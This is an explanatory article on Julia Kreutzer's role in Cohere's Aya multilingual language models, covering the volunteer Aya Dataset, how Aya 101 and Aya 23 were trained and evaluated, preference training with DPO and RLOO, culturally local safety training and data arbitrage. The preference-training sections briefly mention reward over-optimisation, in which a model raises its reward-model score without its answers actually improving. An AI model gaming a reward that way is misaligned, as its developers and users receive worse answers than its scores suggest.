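# Julia Kreutzer's work on the Aya multilingual models

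## Julia Kreutzer, the Aya project and the Aya 101 model

Aya is a series of multilingual language models from Cohere Labs, Cohere's research lab, which was called Cohere For AI when the project began. The first model, Aya 101, came out in February 2024 and takes requests in 101 languages. Aya 23 and Aya Expanse followed later that year, and Tiny Aya in 2026. With Aya 101, the lab also published the Aya Dataset, a large set of questions and answers that volunteers around the world wrote in their own languages. Julia Kreutzer, a researcher at the lab, has worked on the series from the first model to the latest, though her credited role varies by release.

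Kreutzer came to Aya from machine translation. Translation systems normally learn from correct translations, which are expensive to produce. In her doctorate at Heidelberg University, Kreutzer studied how reinforcement learning could improve a system using much weaker signals from its users, such as a rating of a finished sentence. She now describes that work as "RLHF before it was cool", referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a family of methods that developers later used to turn raw language models into chatbots. She then worked on translation at Google in Montreal before joining Cohere. According to her profile page at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, she is now a Senior Research Scientist at Cohere Labs and an associate industry member of Mila. She says her long-term goal is to make language research more accessible.

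In 2022, Kreutzer was first author of an audit of multilingual datasets that other researchers had collected automatically from the web. Both papers behind Aya 101 cite the audit as evidence that such data is often too noisy to trust. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) cites it in arguing that fluent speakers should write the data themselves. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) cites it to explain why people, rather than a filter, inspected part of the training material.

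### How developers train and compare these models

A pretrained language model can do little more than fill in or continue text. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains it further on example requests and answers so that it follows instructions. For example, the Aya Dataset pairs a question in Malay about what nasi lemak is with a paragraph on the coconut-rice dish. After training on enough such pairs, a model tends to answer new questions.

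Preference training, if used, comes later. It makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that were judged better. For example, if a person prefers the paragraph on nasi lemak to the single word "rice", training makes the paragraph more likely and the single word less likely. Since nobody can grade millions of answers by hand, developers often use a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person (say, 0.9 for the paragraph and 0.2 for "rice").

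An LLM judge does similar work during testing. It is a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that reads a prompt with two models' answers and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its answer. If the judge picks model A on 150 of 200 prompts, picks model B on 20 and calls the other 30 ties, A's win rate is 75 per cent and B's is 10 per cent.

Many of the Aya comparisons use the same 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of 15,000 requests and answers that employees of the software company Databricks wrote in English. Singh and colleagues drew 500 prompts from it, and two reviewers removed those that relied on local knowledge, with a third to break ties. For example, they removed a question about why Americans call their game football but kept "Is art useless?" The team then translated the remaining 200 into 101 languages with NLLB, an open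 translation model from Meta.

Machine translation can ruin a test question. One prompt asks which is a species of fish, bleak or weary, but NLLB's Spanish version gives the choices as "discouraged" and "tired". Professional editors therefore corrected the prompts in six languages (Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish). The corrected prompts were still questions that American office workers had thought to ask, so Singh and colleagues also set aside, for each of seven languages, 250 prompts that speakers had originally written in that language.

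### The volunteers and their dataset

Aya began in January 2023, according to Cohere For AI's *The Aya Movement at a glance*, when members of the lab's open-science community, a network of independent researchers, wanted a project to do together. The name is the Twi word for a fern. The project addressed a real gap, the uneven coverage of languages in research. The same presentation lists over 5,000 research papers per million speakers for Irish, 63 for English and 1.5 for Hausa, which has some 70 million speakers. Instruction tuning favoured English, which was the main language of 73 per cent of the popular datasets.

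A total of 2,997 people from 119 countries registered on a website the team built for the project. They had to know a language but didn't need to know machine learning, and nearly half used a phone. "Language Ambassadors" recruited speakers and explained the task to them. The Telugu ambassador tried to include as many Sathakams as possible, a traditional form of verse that chatbots handled badly.

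Contributors could write a new prompt and answer, edit an existing pair, or rate other people's work. Each new pair went to other contributors for editing, and their edits went to others for rating. The existing pairs included about a million machine-translated examples, so newcomers could correct something before they wrote anything of their own. Singh and colleagues kept an edited pair only if the edits changed at least five characters, and kept a language only if it had at least 50 contributions. A leaderboard at first rewarded quantity. Halfway through, the organisers added a quality score based on other contributors' ratings, and answers became noticeably longer.

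The finished dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Of these, 138,844 are original and the rest are edited. Raters approved of about 81 per cent of the original pairs they saw, compared with about 50 per cent for xP3, a widely used multilingual collection built from templates. This is decent evidence that the volunteers' data was better than existing data, although the raters also contributed to the project.

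The dataset covers 65 languages, but some only thinly. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs, while Kurdish has 79. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, the five most active annotators wrote every pair, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. A model trained on the Sindhi data therefore learns from one person's usage, interests and opinions. Peer review cannot have improved the data much in such languages either. One contributor submitted 3,684 items across three languages, at least some of them in the wrong form, with an extract of text as the "prompt" and its continuation as the "answer". Singh and colleagues discuss these problems and acknowledge that they cannot guarantee every entry was reviewed.

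Some of the gaps resulted from conflict rather than the project's design. Burmese started with 35 keen volunteers, who withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar, and the ambassador for Armenian also had to leave because of a conflict.

### How the team built Aya 101

Aya 101 starts from mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model that Google had pretrained on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text in 101 languages. Üstün and colleagues knew that mT5 was old and weaker than newer models, but they chose it because no better open model covered as many languages, and because it is hard to teach a model a language that was missing from its pretraining. This choice limited Aya 101 to mT5's 101 languages, so the team left out the Wolof data that volunteers had contributed to the Aya Dataset.

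The team then collected about 203 million training examples from six sources. They had enough compute to train on only 25 million, so they had to decide how often to draw from each source. The table gives the weights they chose.

| Source | What it is | Examples available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya translations | English instruction datasets, machine-translated | 7.5 million | 47.5% |
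| ShareGPT-Command | User prompts with answers from Cohere's model Command, machine-translated | 6.8 million | 22.5% |
| xP3x | Older research datasets recast as instructions | 168 million | 15% |
| Aya Dataset | The volunteers' pairs | 199,500 | 10% |
| Data Provenance Collection | Public datasets with commercial-use licences | 1.65 million | 3.5% |
| Aya templates | Datasets recast with instructions by fluent speakers | 18.9 million | 1.5% |

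"Recasting" a dataset means inserting its examples into a template. For example, a list of film reviews marked positive or negative becomes thousands of requests of the form "Is this review positive?" This takes little effort and produces a lot of repetitive data with very short answers. At least two reviewers read every xP3x template and removed half of the English ones and over a third of the rest.

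For ShareGPT-Command, the team took about 62,000 English prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT and shared online. OpenAI's terms did not allow training on ChatGPT's answers, so the team discarded them and generated new ones with Command. This made Command a teacher model, meaning that its answers were used to train another model.

Seventy per cent of the training was therefore on machine-translated text, and a tenth was on the volunteers' work. Reaching that tenth took about a dozen passes over each volunteer pair. Üstün and colleagues also tried giving the volunteers' data a quarter of the training, which took more than 30 passes over each pair, and that version did worst on average. They attributed this to the set's small size, not its quality. But when they added the sources step by step, the volunteers' data improved the model's free-form answers.

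A third version relied heavily on templates. It scored 75.1 per cent on multiple-choice tests, against 73.9 per cent for the translation-heavy version, but in GPT-4's comparisons of their free-form answers in five languages, the translation-heavy version won 47 per cent of the time and the template-heavy one 31 per cent. The team released the translation-heavy version. Its reliance on translated data led to some translationese, the unnatural features that mark a text as translated, and the team suspected that errors in that data caused many of the model's grammar mistakes and odd word choices.

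Aya 101 had no preference training. It did get a form of safety training, in a separate variant called Aya Safe. The ordinary model would help with almost anything: human raters found harmful answers to 89 or 90 per cent of a set of malicious requests in Arabic, English and Hindi. To fix this, the team took malicious prompts from two existing test sets and translated them into the remaining languages. They put a safety instruction in front of each prompt and gave it to an early version of Aya, which usually refused. Then they removed the instruction and trained a new model on the bare prompts and the refusals, so that it would refuse without being told to. (The early version had apparently picked up its manners from Command, since its refusals often included the claim that Cohere had trained it.)

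Harmful answers fell to between 4 and 11 per cent, while scores on the general benchmarks dropped by 0.2 to 3.2 points. However, the malicious prompts were originally in English, and Üstün and colleagues acknowledge that they reflect an English-speaking view of harm. The training also did not make the model less likely to produce toxic text in reply to innocent prompts.

### What the tests found in early 2024

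The Aya team compared Aya 101 mainly with mT0 and BLOOMZ, two open models that a largely separate group of researchers had tuned to follow instructions in 46 languages. mT0 has the same base model as Aya 101, while BLOOMZ has a different one and is over 13 times as large. The team also made a control model, mT0x, by training mT5 on the unpruned xP3x data in all 101 languages. The table shows percentage accuracy on four kinds of multiple-choice task that the team had kept out of its training data.

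| Model | XCOPA (cause or effect) | XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | XStoryCloze (story endings) | XWinograd (what a pronoun refers to) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 90.0 | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| mT0 | 75.6 | 55.3 | 87.2 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| mT0x | 71.7 | 45.9 | 85.1 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| BLOOMZ | 64.3 | 52.0 | 82.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

Aya 101 leads mT0 by one point, and mT0 scores higher on pronouns. The more interesting comparison is with the control, mT0x, which used the old kind of data but covered 101 languages instead of 46. It scored about seven points below mT0, and the Aya mixture recovered that loss. Because mT0x and Aya 101 share a base model and a list of languages, the eight-point gap between them comes from the data and its weighting. Aya 101's lead over BLOOMZ is just as large but harder to interpret, because the base models differ.

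None of these models was strong in absolute terms. On a translated version of MMLU, an exam where guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, Aya 101 averaged 37.3 per cent over 31 languages and mT0 averaged 31.5.

The differences were larger in free-form answers to the Dolly prompts. With GPT-4 as judge, Aya 101 beat mT0 in 87 per cent of cases and mT0x in 86 per cent. Paid professional annotators, working in seven languages, preferred it to each model in 77 per cent of cases, though elsewhere in the same paper Üstün and colleagues give 80 per cent over mT0 and 75 per cent over mT0x. They ran no such comparison with BLOOMZ.

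GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 77.3 per cent of the comparisons between Aya 101 and mT0, and on 70.4 per cent of those between Aya 101 and mT0x. This was about as often as two humans rating the same answers agreed with each other, which ranged from 65 to 77 per cent. However, GPT-4 favoured Aya 101 more than the human raters did. It called only 3 per cent of comparisons a tie, while people called 15 per cent a tie, often because both answers were bad. People also marked Aya 101 down in some cases for severe errors or invented content that GPT-4 did not penalise.

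Length probably contributed to GPT-4's preference for Aya 101, since LLM judges are known to favor long answers and Aya 101's averaged 310 characters to mT0's 49. Length may also explain some of the human preference, though a 49-character answer often isn't what the user asked for. The annotators said they chose Aya 101's answers, despite their flaws, because they dealt with the request more fully and made more sense. The safest conclusion is that Aya 101 was clearly the better assistant, but by a smaller margin than GPT-4's judgments suggested.

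Üstün and colleagues won a Best Paper Award for this work at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main conference.

### How open is Aya?

Cohere For AI presents Aya as "as much a protest against how research is done" as a technical contribution. The organization objects that a few labs in a few countries make most of the breakthroughs, and instead proposes working with independent researchers, linguists and enthusiasts anywhere.

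The author lists give this some support. The dataset paper has 33 authors, of whom only ten gave Cohere or its lab as their affiliation. Fourteen came from the volunteer community and nine from universities, companies and institutes elsewhere. The model paper is more of a company product, with eight of its 17 authors at Cohere or the lab, including both corresponding authors. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since volunteers can write prompts on a phone, while training a 13-billion-parameter model takes far more computing power.

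In February 2024 the lab released the model, the Aya Dataset and a larger collection of 513 million templated and translated examples, along with the test prompts and the code of the annotation website. The model and the data carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and change them and to sell what they build. Üstün and colleagues also published their data weights and training settings. However, Cohere's terms forbade training other models on Command's answers, so the team needed a special exception to do it. An outside group that wanted to make similar data would have had to ask for the same exception.

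The later models Aya 23, Aya Expanse and Tiny Aya are less open than Aya 101. They are open-weights releases, so anyone can download the parameters, but their licences limit them to non-commercial use. The Tiny Aya release includes a pretrained base model, a general instruction-tuned version and three regional ones, according to the abstract on Mila's page. A licence that forbids commercial use does not meet the usual definition of open source. A start-up that wants to sell a Hindi or Turkish assistant may build it on Aya 101, but would need separate terms from Cohere to use Aya Expanse, which covers both languages better.

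This matters more for Aya than for most models because unpaid volunteers did the early work. They received points, a place on the leaderboard, their names in the credits and in some cases a T-shirt (though not in Somalia, Yemen or Palestine, where couriers would not deliver or shipping one shirt cost an estimated 294 dollars). Singh and colleagues write that community, identity and social justice, rather than money, motivated the volunteers. Their data is still free for everyone, but Apache 2.0 also allows a company to train a restricted model on it. A volunteer who joined a protest against closed research could reasonably have expected the later models to be as free as the first. "Open science" is a fair description of the 2024 dataset and of Aya 101, but the accurate term for the models since is "open weights".

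Kreutzer's individual contribution to this first phase is hard to determine. She is listed 30th of 33 authors on the dataset paper and 16th of 17 on the model paper, and is not a corresponding author on either. Neither paper's main text specifies which author did what. Cohere For AI lists her in the core team for Aya 101 and in the team that handled its public release and engineering, but each list includes dozens of people and gives one description of the work for all of them.

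## Aya 23 and preference training in 23 languages

Aya 101 covered 101 languages, but it inherited the weaknesses of its old base model, mT5. For the next release, in May 2024, Cohere For AI gave up most of those languages for a better base model. Aya 23 covers 23 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese, and has versions with 8 billion and 35 billion parameters.

In *Aya 23*, Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues (2024) describe the release as an experiment in "depth vs breadth". Languages share a model's parameters, so adding more tends to make the model worse at each one, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality. The team chose the 23 languages to match the pretraining data of Command R, the Cohere model they tuned further to make the 35B version. The list therefore excludes Zulu, Malagasy and Telugu, though volunteers had written data in all three. Only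 about 55,000 of the volunteers' 204,000 pairs were in languages Aya 23 covers.

The new base made a large difference. On the translated MMLU exam, averaged over 14 languages, Aya 101 scored 41.1 per cent, the 8B model 48.2 and the 35B model 58.2. On school mathematics in seven languages, the scores were 8.1, 36.6 and 53.7. GPT-4 preferred the 8B model's free-form answers to Aya 101's in 82.4 per cent of comparisons. Paid annotators also preferred them, but only by 50.8 per cent to 35.6. In English the annotators were evenly split, while GPT-4 preferred Aya 23 in 82 per cent of comparisons. The annotators saw an unfinished version of the model, which may explain some of this gap. Still, GPT-4 had also overrated Aya 101, and the lab's next study relied entirely on GPT-4's judgements.

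Kreutzer is 12th of the 16 authors. The team gave Aya 23 no preference training, which made the 8B model a good starting point for the preference training study because any later change in its answers would come from that training.

### Building the preference data

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (July 2024), Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues tested preference training in all 23 languages. Kreutzer is the fourth of six authors and not one of the three corresponding authors. An earlier project, Okapi, had used machine-translated English data for preference training, and its models were weaker than multilingual models without preference training. Dang and colleagues suspected that the translated data was the cause.

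The team took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and translated them into the other 22 languages. For each prompt, Command R+, Cohere's strongest multilingual model at the time, wrote an answer directly in the prompt's language. The older Command, which was mainly good at English, answered in English, and the team machine-translated the result. A Cohere reward model then ranked the two answers, placing the translated one second 91 per cent of the time. Training on these pairs should therefore steer a model away from translationese.

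However, the two answers differ in more than translation, because a weaker model wrote the translated one. In a companion study on safety, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues translated the winning answers from an English preference dataset and compared them with new answers from Command R+. GPT-4 preferred Command R+ only 56 per cent of the time overall, though around 70 per cent in most languages. The prompts and the judge were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Command's weakness accounts for a good part of the 91 per cent.

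### DPO and RLOO

Dang and colleagues compared two ways of doing the training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works offline, on a fixed set of answer pairs. For each pair it minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model drifts from the original. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.41 with β at 0.5, the value used in this study.

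REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) works online. The model writes k new answers to each prompt during training, a reward model scores them, and the parameters move in this direction:

update = (1/k) · Σᵢ [ R(yᵢ) − average R of the other k−1 answers ] · ∇ log π(yᵢ)

R is the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The last term, ∇ log π(yᵢ), is the change to the parameters that makes answer yᵢ more likely. The term in brackets, called the advantage, sets the size of that change, and a negative advantage reverses it. Dang and colleagues used two answers per prompt. If their rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, the first answer has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 and the second has 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Without the subtraction, both scores would be positive and training would reinforce both answers.

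RLOO needs the prompts and a reward model but not the prepared pairs, so only DPO could benefit from the contrast between translated and direct answers.

In *Back to Basics* (February 2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued for using RLOO instead of PPO, then the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kreutzer was the fifth of eight authors. PPO treats every token as a separate decision and can need four models in memory at once, including a "critic" that predicts the reward from a half-finished answer. It also clips updates that would change the model too much. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that these precautions suit systems that start out acting more or less at random. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible next tokens, so destructive updates are rare. In their runs, clipping took effect less than 5 per cent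 of the time, and removing it did no harm.

They also argued that the whole answer should count as one decision, since the reward model scores only finished answers. They supported this by citing, among others, a 2017 paper with Kreutzer as first author. The setting resembles her doctoral research, where the ratings were also for finished sentences.

In their test on English summaries, GPT-4 rated RLOO's output above the reference summaries 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 67.6 per cent for PPO and 66.6 for DPO. On dialogue with a Llama model, the figures were 64.1 for RLOO, 32.0 for PPO and 61.9 for DPO. PPO's dialogue answers averaged only 16 tokens, about a quarter of the length of RLOO's, so those runs may have been badly tuned. All the tests were in English and none used human judges. Ahmadian and colleagues also acknowledged that they hadn't studied reward over-optimisation,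 in which a model learns to score higher on the reward model without its answers getting better.

### Results in 23 languages

Dang and colleagues trained Aya 23 8B on four data mixtures with each method. GPT-4 then compared each new model with the original on the 200 translated Dolly prompts in every language. The table shows the average percentage of wins and losses.

| Training data | DPO wins | DPO losses | RLOO wins | RLOO losses |
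|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3 | 40.6 | 46.4 | 38.9 |
| 5 languages, 10,000 prompts each | 43.8 | 39.1 | 54.4 | 35.8 |
| 23 languages, about 2,200 prompts each | 47.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| 23 languages, 10,000 prompts each | 50.2 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 37.0 |

GPT-4 could rate a comparison as a tie, so a model could beat the original with a win rate below 50 per cent. The English-only DPO model did so narrowly, winning 43.3 per cent of comparisons, losing 40.6 per cent and tying 16.1 per cent. All eight models won more often than they lost.

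DPO improved as the team added languages and then more data. RLOO made nearly all its gains with the first five languages (English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese). Its last three win rates are within a point of each other, too close to rank. On summarisation, though, RLOO's win rate rose from 65.1 per cent with five languages to 70.7 with 23.

The effect on English is less certain. Training on 23 languages instead of English only, with the total fixed at 50,000 prompts, raised RLOO's English win rate from 47.5 to 53.0 per cent and lowered DPO's from 52.0 to 44.5. Dang and colleagues interpret this to mean that multilingual training helps English under RLOO, but that languages interfere with each other under DPO. However, the win rates were measured on only 200 English prompts, so the differences amount to 11 and 15 prompts.

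RLOO beat DPO on every mixture when averaged over the languages, though it lost one direct comparison, on English prompts after English-only training, by 37.5 per cent to 46.5. Length doesn't explain its lead. On the summaries, the best DPO model averaged 234 tokens, the best RLOO model 171 and the original model 138, so an LLM judge biased towards long answers would have favoured DPO.

It is less clear that RLOO won because it works online, since the RLOO runs also learned from the model's own answers rather than other models' answers, as the DPO runs did. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) separated these factors in *CroCo*. They had Tiny Aya and a European model, EuroLLM-9B, write 64 answers to each prompt, scored the answers with a reward model, and ran ordinary offline DPO on pairs of each model's own answers. According to one LLM judge, the trained Tiny Aya beat the original in all seven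 languages, with win rates from 55.5 to 66.3 per cent, though a second judge put it slightly behind in Danish and English. EuroLLM's benchmark gains were smaller when it learned from Tiny Aya's answers instead of its own. An online version of DPO did no better than the offline one.

Much of RLOO's advantage in 2024 may therefore have come from learning from the model's own answers. However, Zhang and colleagues tested the online version only in Danish and with fewer answers per prompt, and they call the result suggestive. Their reward model was built on a multilingual base but trained only on English preferences. This qualifies Dang and colleagues' conclusion that multilingual preference data is necessary, because prompts in many languages may be enough, at least for the European languages in the later study.

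### Transfer, collapse and cost

The five-language runs also tested cross-lingual transfer, because 18 languages were missing from their training data. In those languages RLOO won 54.9 per cent of comparisons and lost 35.5, about as good as its overall average. With English-only training, it won 46.3 per cent and lost 39.3 in the other 22 languages. DPO transferred much less. Even after training on five languages, it led the original model by only 3.8 points in the unseen ones. These languages were unseen only in preference training, since Aya 23 had already learned all 23 in pretraining and instruction tuning. The result therefore gives no reason to expect that preference training would help in a language outside the 23, such as Zulu.

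The largest RLOO run deteriorated sharply after half a pass through the data, so the 53.4 per cent in the table comes from its best checkpoint. Every other run was at its best at the end of two passes. Dang and colleagues suspected reward over-optimisation, because more languages and prompts gave the model more chances to produce answers that the reward model overrated. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits with *M-RewardBench* (2024), which evaluated reward models in 23 languages and found them significantly worse outside English. The Cohere reward model, however, had agreed with GPT-4 on 87.3 per cent of rankings across the 23 languages, about the same as in English. That check used answers from Command and Command R+, and a reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can still fail on the odd ones that a model produces in training.

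Preference training had little effect on benchmark averages. The MMLU score went from 48.2 per cent to 48.5 with DPO and 48.0 with RLOO, and the mathematics score went from 36.6 to 36.1 with DPO and 35.1 with RLOO. But the Spanish mathematics score fell from 45.2 to 38.4 with RLOO. This single drop could be noise, though averages can hide real losses, as Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) later found in *GRPO Beyond English*. They used a relative of RLOO to train nine models on puzzles with checkable answers, without preferences or a reward model. Training in one language usually helped in others, and English was often not the best language to train in. However, some Qwen3 models trained only in Swahili or Telugu became far worse at unfamiliar tasks containing English text, while their performance in the training language held up.

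The abstract of the 2024 study combines results from two models. The 54.4 per cent win rate over Aya 23 is from the five-language RLOO model, while the win rates of 69.5 per cent over Google's Gemma, 72.4 over Meta's Llama 3 and 77.5 over Mistral are from the largest RLOO run. The original Aya 23 already had most of this lead, winning 62.1, 66.6 and 69.0 per cent of comparisons with the same three models. In English, the preference-trained model still lost to both Llama 3 and Mistral.

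Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the ShareGPT prompts come disproportionately from Western users, that the study ignores dialects, and that 23 languages is a small fraction of the world's roughly 7,000. They had the resources to train only the 8B model, for which a single run could take five days on eight high-end processors. The lack of human raters is at least as serious a limit, given how much GPT-4 and people had differed over Aya 23. Other researchers also can't easily repeat the work because, according to *CAPO* (2025), a later paper on multilingual preference training, neither this study's preference data nor that of the companion study on safety was made public.

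### Harms that depend on culture

That companion study addressed a weakness in Aya 23, which had no targeted safety training. GPT-4 judged 51.9 per cent of the 8B version's answers to a set of malicious prompts harmful, which was lower than Aya 101's 84.0 per cent but still high. Aya 101's separate safety training had relied on translated English prompts.

Aakanksha and colleagues, with Kreutzer as fifth of seven authors, paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 malicious prompts. The writers labelled each harm as global if people everywhere would recognise it, such as a request for help with suicide, or local if recognising it takes knowledge of a culture or its history. For example, one Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. Only someone who knows that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine school system has neglected would recognise this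 as an attack. About a third of the prompts involved local harms. The lab released these prompts but not the preference data.

The experiments covered the six languages that the prompts shared with Aya 23: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The team took 100 prompts per language, half global and half local, and had Command R+ produce variations. Command R+ and Aya 23 35B answered them, and GPT-4 chose the better answer to each. This gave 5,457 safety examples, which the team mixed with 30,000 general ones.

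The researchers first instruction-tuned an early version of Aya 23 8B on the preferred answers alone. This cut harmful answers by 56.6 per cent, as judged by GPT-4, and the new model won 67.4 per cent of comparisons with the original on ordinary Dolly prompts. Adding DPO raised the win rate to 71 per cent, but the reduction in harm fell slightly to 54.7 per cent. DPO without the extra instruction tuning did worse on both measures. Most of the improvement in safety and helpfulness therefore came from training on good example answers, while preference training mainly added some general quality.

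Human raters also found fewer harmful answers to malicious prompts after training, but they judged more answers harmful than GPT-4 did. They flagged 56.7 per cent of the original model's answers, compared with GPT-4's 30.8 per cent, and 30.5 per cent of the final model's, compared with GPT-4's 14.4 per cent.

The team then varied the kind of safety examples in the mixture. These are the percentages of harmful answers after instruction tuning and DPO, as judged by GPT-4:

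| Safety examples used | On local prompts | On global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on local harms alone worked best, even against global ones. This surprised Aakanksha and colleagues, who had no firm explanation. The effect may not be robust, since the differences were much smaller in the models that had only instruction tuning. The researchers also warned that GPT-4 may judge local harms poorly. The benefits varied by language, with harmful answers falling by 79 per cent in Arabic but by only 32 per cent in French, where local harms increased.

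Later work supports the use of local examples. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes a project that collected preferences from annotators in their own cultural settings. Training on these preferences substantially reduced culturally harmful answers without making the model worse at answering questions.

The evidence on transfer between languages is less encouraging. Aakanksha and colleagues tested their models only in widely spoken languages that were also in the safety training. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested a range of open models in up to 60 languages and found that good results in English didn't reliably predict good results elsewhere. Localised prompts exposed some failures that plain translations missed, although most models failed less often on the localised prompts overall. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in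 Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the models it examined, harmful prompts in languages with little training data were only weakly connected to the patterns that English safety training had produced, whether the prompts were literal translations or local versions. That evidence is correlational, but it suggests that making a model safe in such a language will require safety data in that language.

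## Aya Expanse: data arbitrage, preference training and model merging combined

Kreutzer's documented link to Aya Expanse, the generation of models that followed Aya 23, is her preference research. *Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the report on the models, cites *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* and *Back to Basics*, all of which she co-wrote. She is not one of the report's 45 authors, but it thanks her among colleagues who "supported various aspects of this project". She also did not co-write the papers behind the two new parts of the recipe, data arbitrage and model merging.

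Aya Expanse covers the same 23 languages as Aya 23 and has versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The team built it on newer models from Cohere's Command series and changed almost everything after pretraining.

### Selecting the training answers

Kreutzer co-wrote an earlier study of an idea close to data arbitrage, though the Aya Expanse team doesn't cite it. She is the third of five authors on *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024), by Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, which examines what a model picks up, including unintended traits, when it trains on another model's answers. After the researchers trained the open model Mixtral on answers that Meta's LLaMA 2 7B had written to ordinary prompts, its answers doubled in length and its toxicity scores rose by up to 40 per cent.

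The researchers then tried to control the effect with a method they call active inheritance. For each prompt, they collect several answers, score each one on a chosen quality, and train on the best. This works even for qualities that training can't target directly, such as variety of vocabulary. Ordinary training needs a smooth formula that shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, and a vocabulary count doesn't provide one. Active inheritance uses the score only to select the data, then trains on that data with normal instruction tuning.

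The table shows the results for Mixtral when LLaMA 2 7B supplied ten answers per prompt. As a control, the researchers also trained on answers picked at random from the ten.

| Quality targeted | Before training | Random answers | Selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| Vocabulary variety (MTLD score) | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |

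Most of the extra length came from the change of teacher, since randomly chosen answers increased length nearly as much as selected ones. Toxicity is more convincing evidence that selection works, because it rose with randomly chosen answers and fell sharply with selected ones. Shimabucoro and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for one quality may change others that they didn't measure.

### Data arbitrage

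A month later, Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Arbitrage*, applied the same kind of selection to languages. No available model was the best teacher in every language, so they drew on several and tried to find the best one for each prompt. They compared three ways of doing this:

- Fixed routing sends every prompt in a language to a teacher already known to be good at it.
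- Reward-based routing has every teacher answer, and a reward model picks the answer with the highest score.
- Learned routing uses a small model that reads only the prompt and predicts which teacher would score highest. Only that teacher then answers.

Suppose a prompt asks in Turkish how to prune a fig tree. Aya 23's answer would score 0.82, Gemma 2's 0.74 and Llama 3's 0.51. Reward-based routing keeps Aya 23's answer but has to generate all three. A learned router might wrongly predict that Gemma 2 would do best and get the slightly worse 0.74 answer, but it generates only one. Fixed routing would use whichever model the team had assigned to Turkish, even if another would have answered this prompt better.

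The full pool had nine teachers. Three were general models (Aya 23 8B, Llama 3 and Gemma 2), two specialised in Chinese and Turkish, and the team trained the other four on groups of related or neighbouring languages, covering 15 languages in all. The student was also Aya 23 8B. It learned from 70,000 prompts in seven languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Turkish and Ukrainian), and GPT-4 judged the results in the same languages.

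Students trained with reward-based routing beat those trained by single teachers by an average of 56.5 per cent. This is a relative gain, not a difference in percentage points. For example, a student that won 50 comparisons and lost 32 would show a gain of about 56 per cent. In their abstract, Odumakinde and colleagues present the 56.5 per cent as the gain over the best single teacher, but in their results they report that gain as 28.1 per cent. The smaller figure is more useful to a developer, who would otherwise use the best teacher available.

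Fixed routing gained an average of 34.7 per cent over the single teachers and learned routing 25.6 per cent, though learned routing beat the best single teacher by only 3.2 per cent. Students trained with learned routing also wrote answers 68 per cent longer than the baselines did, which may have led GPT-4 to rate them more highly. With reward-based routing, answers were only 14 per cent longer, so length is less likely to explain its lead.

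The reward model's choices show why it is risky to assign each language to a fixed teacher. It picked Llama 3 for 60 per cent of English prompts and Aya 23 for 53 per cent of Arabic ones. It chose the Chinese specialist's answers for 30.7 per cent of Chinese prompts, but the Turkish specialist's for only 0.6 per cent of Turkish ones, so sending every Turkish prompt to the Turkish specialist would have been a bad choice. Turkish and Ukrainian benefited more from arbitrage than the other five languages. But both have far more online text than a language like Zulu, and arbitrage can't help much with a language that every teacher model handles poorly.

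### The recipe in order

For Aya Expanse, the team first trained a pool of models on different groups of languages. Every model in the pool answered each prompt, an internal Cohere reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the training example for instruction tuning.

The first round of preference training, offline DPO, reused those scores. The team paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, so for the fig-tree prompt, Aya 23's answer would be the better one and Llama 3's the worse. Unlike the pairs in the July study of preference training, these didn't depend on machine translation for the worse answer.

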